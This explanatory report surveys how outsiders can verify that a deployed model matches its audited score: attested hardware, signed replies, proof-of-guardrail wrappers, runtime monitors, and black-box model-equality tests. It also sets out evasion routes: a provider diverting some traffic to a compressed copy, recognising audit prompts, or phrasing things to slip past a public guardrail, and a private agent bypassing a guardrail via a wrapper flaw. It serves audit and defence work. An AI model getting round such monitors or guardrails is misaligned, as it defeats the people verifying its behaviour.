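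An operator can set most of these items in advance, but conversation history and retrieved documents vary from patient to patient. A developer can only test the model on a sample of realistic histories and documents, so the score applies to conversations like those.

### Signing each reply

The most direct way to connect a score to a service is to attach the same hash to the score and to the service's replies. The company could write a manifest, a file that lists the decoding settings and the hashes of the weights, system prompt, filters and tools. The TEE that runs the test signs the score together with the manifest's hash. The TEE behind the chatbot loads everything listed in the manifest, checks it and signs each reply together with the same hash.

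The inference step of Attestable Audits already links replies to an audited model in this way, and PAL\*M's session attestations add the conversation history. A zero-knowledge proof for each reply could replace the trusted hardware, but it would take far more computation.

Serving a model from protected hardware, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE), reduces throughput only modestly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one H100 GPU with and without a TEE. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced throughput by 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With a single request, it reduced throughput by 15%.

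Few patients would check a signature, so the hospital's website would have to do it for them. It would also have to reject unsigned replies, because otherwise a dishonest company could sign the tested model's replies and send unsigned ones from another model.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A developer can prove that its system uses a particular filter, or guardrail, while keeping the system private. In the proof-of-guardrail system that Jin and colleagues built, a public wrapper program contains the guardrail, and the TEE hashes the wrapper when it starts. The developer then loads a private agent, an AI system that can use tools, into the wrapper. The agent's inputs and outputs pass through the guardrail, and the TEE signs the reply.

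They tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model. Generating and checking replies took 25% to 38% longer inside the TEE, and each signature added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the TEE had to keep the whole guardrail program in memory.

GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3, the content-safety guardrail's model, both ran on other companies' servers, so the TEE could not hash their weights, just as it cannot hash those of any remote scorer. The verifier has to decide whether to trust those companies.

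Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. Their second guardrail, a fact-checker, caught 81% of false answers but also flagged 39% of true ones. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and find wording that gets past it. A financial news bot, for example, could give misleading advice with a valid proof attached.

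The private agent is another risk because the TEE does not hash it. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the guardrail. The suggested remedy is to limit the private part to prompts, which cannot run as code.

The proof is most useful when the attested test measured the model and the guardrail together, because the score then reflects the guardrail's ordinary mistakes.

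### Evidence from while the program runs

A TEE hashes software when it starts, so the hash does not show what happens afterwards. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) points out that remote attestation does not even show that the attested code ran. An attacker who exploits a bug in a machine-learning library could change the weights after the program has hashed them, or make a router send requests to the wrong model.

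*Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis, presents PAL\*M together with a second system, EVOLVE, that addresses this weakness. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, describe how EVOLVE works:

1. Before deployment, an addition to the compiler rewrites the program. Writes to memory, except to temporary local variables, now go through a monitor. So do calls whose destination the program decides while running.
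2. The monitor is part of the virtual machine's firmware, so the hardware hashes it at startup.
3. A user requests a particular model. The monitor allows only that model's code, and any library code it shares with other models, to write to the output area.
4. Four flags record whether the model started, whether it finished, whether all writes were permitted and whether all calls were permitted.
5. The hardware signs a report containing the input, the output and the flags. The evidence is valid only if all four flags equal 1.

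The test application offered a choice between a small and a large classifier. Suppose a user requests the large one, but an attacker redirects the program so that the small one runs instead. The small model's code has no permission to write to the output area, so the monitor blocks the write and sets a flag to 0.

In tests on five public datasets, a request took on average 1.07 times as long with EVOLVE for models made of decision trees and 2.13 times as long for neural networks. The largest increase was under 2 milliseconds. Neural networks slowed down more because they write to memory more often, and each check takes about half a microsecond.

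The team used F\*, a language for verified programming, to prove that the individual checks are correct, but did not prove this for the whole monitor. The rules protect the input, the output, the flags and the monitor itself. They don't forbid writes to a model's weights, so the weights need separate protection, such as read-only memory.

EVOLVE cannot yet protect a large language model. The monitor does not detect what a GPU writes to memory, and NVIDIA's drivers need an operating-system kernel, which the current design does not support. The largest model in the tests took up 29 MB.

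### Testing a service from outside

Many services offer no attestation, and some may not serve the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. 187 academic papers had used these services, and an audit of three of the services found signs that the model was misrepresented at some of the addresses tested.

An outsider with only an interface can compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a standard way of checking whether two sets of data come from the same distribution:

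1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts and collects, say, ten answers to each from the trusted copy and ten from the service, using the same settings.
2. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. This count is their similarity.
3. The auditor calculates

difference = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

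4. The auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the difference each time.
5. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

For example, if two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, but two answers from different sets match at only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero.

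In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77% for models with compressed weights or watermarked text. It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which providers commonly make.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models from nine companies. They flagged 11 as producing different outputs from Meta's published weights, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. No audit cost more than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Together.ai, which coauthor Percy Liang co-founded, passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed changes that could affect outputs.

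A flag shows that the answers differ, but they aren't necessarily worse. On a coding test, how much the answers differed explained only 39% of the variation in the score gap between two services.

### What outside tests miss

Lightly compressed models are hard to detect. Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit copies well, but when Cai and colleagues applied the same kind of test to smaller models, they detected fewer than 20% of the 8-bit copies. They also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy, and these did no better than guessing.

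Benchmark scores are not much help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at its original precision and 77.8% with 8-bit weights.

Providers can also mix models. When 20% of answers came from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model, the two-sample test detected the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would wrongly flag an honest provider. As in query-based fairness audits, a provider may recognise the auditor's prompts and treat them differently.

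*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that is harder to recognise because it sends ordinary user questions, each only once. For each question, the auditor generates 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model, adds the service's answer, and ranks all 101 by how predictable their words are under that copy. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank.

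The share of requests that went to a substitute varied from 0% to 100%. Averaged over that range, the test detected 4-bit copies 39% to 64% of the time and 8-bit copies only 5% to 13% of the time. It detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules 86% to 90% of the time.

Trivial differences can cause false alarms. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the two-sample test flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged it 21% of the time. Their own test was less sensitive to the missing space, but it needs the model's weights, so it works only for open-weight models.

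A newer test needs only text from an official version of the model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a service to choose from short lists of, for example, numbers or colours, because different models pick different items most often. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question.

For each of four models examined in detail, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the audit's verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost less than 5 cents. However, none of the substitutes was a compressed copy of the claimed model, and a dishonest service could learn to recognise the audit's five fixed questions.

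The same model can fail this test if its configuration changes. After minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. A DeepSeek model almost never passed after moderate changes, such as adding an instruction to answer in lowercase. This sensitivity is useful to a verifier because an attested score also depends on the configuration. But the test cannot distinguish a changed model from a changed configuration.

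Miao and colleagues can also estimate the share of requests that go to a different model. In simulations where half the requests did, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 queries and 3 with 1,000. This assumes that the service chooses which requests to divert at random, at a constant rate and without recognising the audit.

According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), outside auditors usually cannot control how a commercial service samples its answers or see its internal logs. If the developer of a closed model is also its only host, auditors also have no independent copy to compare the service with.

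An attested evaluation could fill this gap. The TEE could run the tested configuration on the auditor's prompts and sign the answers, which the auditor would use as the trusted set. The auditor would have to keep the prompts secret from the developer until the audit, and should mix them with ordinary traffic.

### A 4-bit copy behind a full-precision score

Suppose the medical model scored 70% at full precision, but the company serves a 4-bit copy whose true score on the same 500 questions is 67%. Assume a within-prompt variance of 0.09, as in the earlier example with a 70% score. The table shows what the hospital could learn from each kind of evidence.

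| Evidence | Queries | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|
| Signed replies that include the hash of the weights in use | 1 | The weights differ, but not by how much the score has fallen |
| Repeating the test with one answer per question | 500 | A typical estimate is a fall of 3 points, give or take 3.7 |
| Repeating the test with ten answers per question | 5,000 | A typical estimate is a fall of 3 points, give or take 1.2 |
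| Two-sample test with 25 prompts | 250 | About a 77% chance of detecting that something differs |

The margins assume the attested test used the same number of answers per question. With one answer per question, the hospital could not rule out that the score had stayed the same. Repeating the test also requires the questions and the scorer, which the company may keep secret. The 77% is the median for several kinds of change, so the rate for this model could be higher or lower.

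The hospital could run three two-sample tests and complain if any of them detected a difference. If the tests were independent, this would raise the chance of catching the 4-bit copy to about 99%. It would also raise the chance of wrongly accusing an honest company from 5% to 14%, unless the hospital set a stricter threshold for each test.

The company could make detection harder by sending only a fifth of requests to the 4-bit copy. The average score would fall by just 0.6 points, and a two-sample test might do no better than chance. A fifth of replies would still come from a model with no attested score. If the hospital required a signature on every reply, the first reply from the 4-bit copy would expose the substitution.

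### How much change ends a measurement

Any update to the weights changes their hash, so a strict verifier would reject the old score after every update. This is safe but leads to unnecessary measurements, because an update can change a model without changing the measured property. For example, a lender could replace its loan model with one that approves different people but the same share of each group, which would leave the parity gap unchanged.

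*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) develops a theory of such updates for classifiers. Earlier work required an updated model to give the same answers as the old one on the audited cases, which left almost no room to improve the model. In Ajarra and Basu's approach, the owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the class of models that might replace it. The auditor estimates the parity gap and looks for models in that class with the same gap.

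Weak auditing means finding one such model, and strong auditing means finding all of them. The auditor chooses ε and δ in advance, and in both cases the chance of an error of ε or more must be at most δ. Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of auditing are possible for any finite class of models. For infinite classes, they introduce a measure of complexity, the SP dimension, to calculate how many samples weak auditing needs.

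The theory does not carry over easily to generative models. A chatbot combined with a yes-or-no scorer is in effect a classifier that labels each prompt, somewhat randomly, as "harmful answer" or "harmless answer". But the auditor would have to search a class of possible language models, and each candidate would need its own test.

Experiments suggest that even small updates have wide effects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), their test had a better than even chance of detecting a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A developer therefore cannot assume that an update about one subject leaves scores on others unchanged.

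A small change in precision does not guarantee a small change in score. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights lost less than 1 point on GSM8K, the mathematics test, while Llama 3 8B lost nearly 4. The smaller model's score varied by several points between runs, so part of its drop may be due to chance.

Without a theory for generative models, the practical answer is to repeat the test after an update. The developer and verifier can agree beforehand on the largest acceptable fall in the score, such as 2 points. With 500 questions and ten answers to each before and after the update, the margin of error for the change is about 1.2 points, so the old claim would still hold if the measured fall were less than 0.8 points.

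Claims about rare failures need more caution. If an update made a fatal recommendation 100 times as likely, raising its rate from one in a million answers to one in 10,000, an average score would barely change. A developer that used 3 million failure-free samples to support a claim about such a rare failure would need another 3 million after the update, or a more efficient method that the verifier accepts.
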